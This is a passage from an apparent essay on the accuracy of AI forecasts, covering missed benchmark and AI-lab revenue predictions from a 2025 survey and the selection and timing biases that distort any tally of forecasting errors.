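In this table, "misjudged methods" covers two mistakes. A forecaster may judge the problems' difficulty correctly but fail to foresee a better model, or may overestimate how hard the problems are for any model. The MATH forecast probably involved both. Without a record of the resources each score required, nobody can reliably tell the two mistakes apart.

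One of the largest misses fits none of the causes well. The 2025 survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters had assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. They had underestimated demand, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI in general.

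We can't estimate an error rate from these cases, since they were included largely because somebody noticed that they missed. A different selection could reverse the balance between forecasts that were too slow and too fast. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several forecasts of much faster progress that year than occurred, including a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem and Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. A fair estimate needs a list of questions chosen before the results were known. The survey's five benchmarks meet that condition, and the median forecast was close on two, too low on two and too high on one, but five related questions over one year are far too few for a reliable estimate.

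Timing also biases the record of missed forecasts towards those that were too slow. A forecast that a problem will last until 2050 fails as soon as AI solves it, but a forecast of human-level AI by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030 has passed. During a period of rapid progress, the forecasts that have already failed will therefore include many of the cautious ones, while most of the boldest won't have reached their deadlines.
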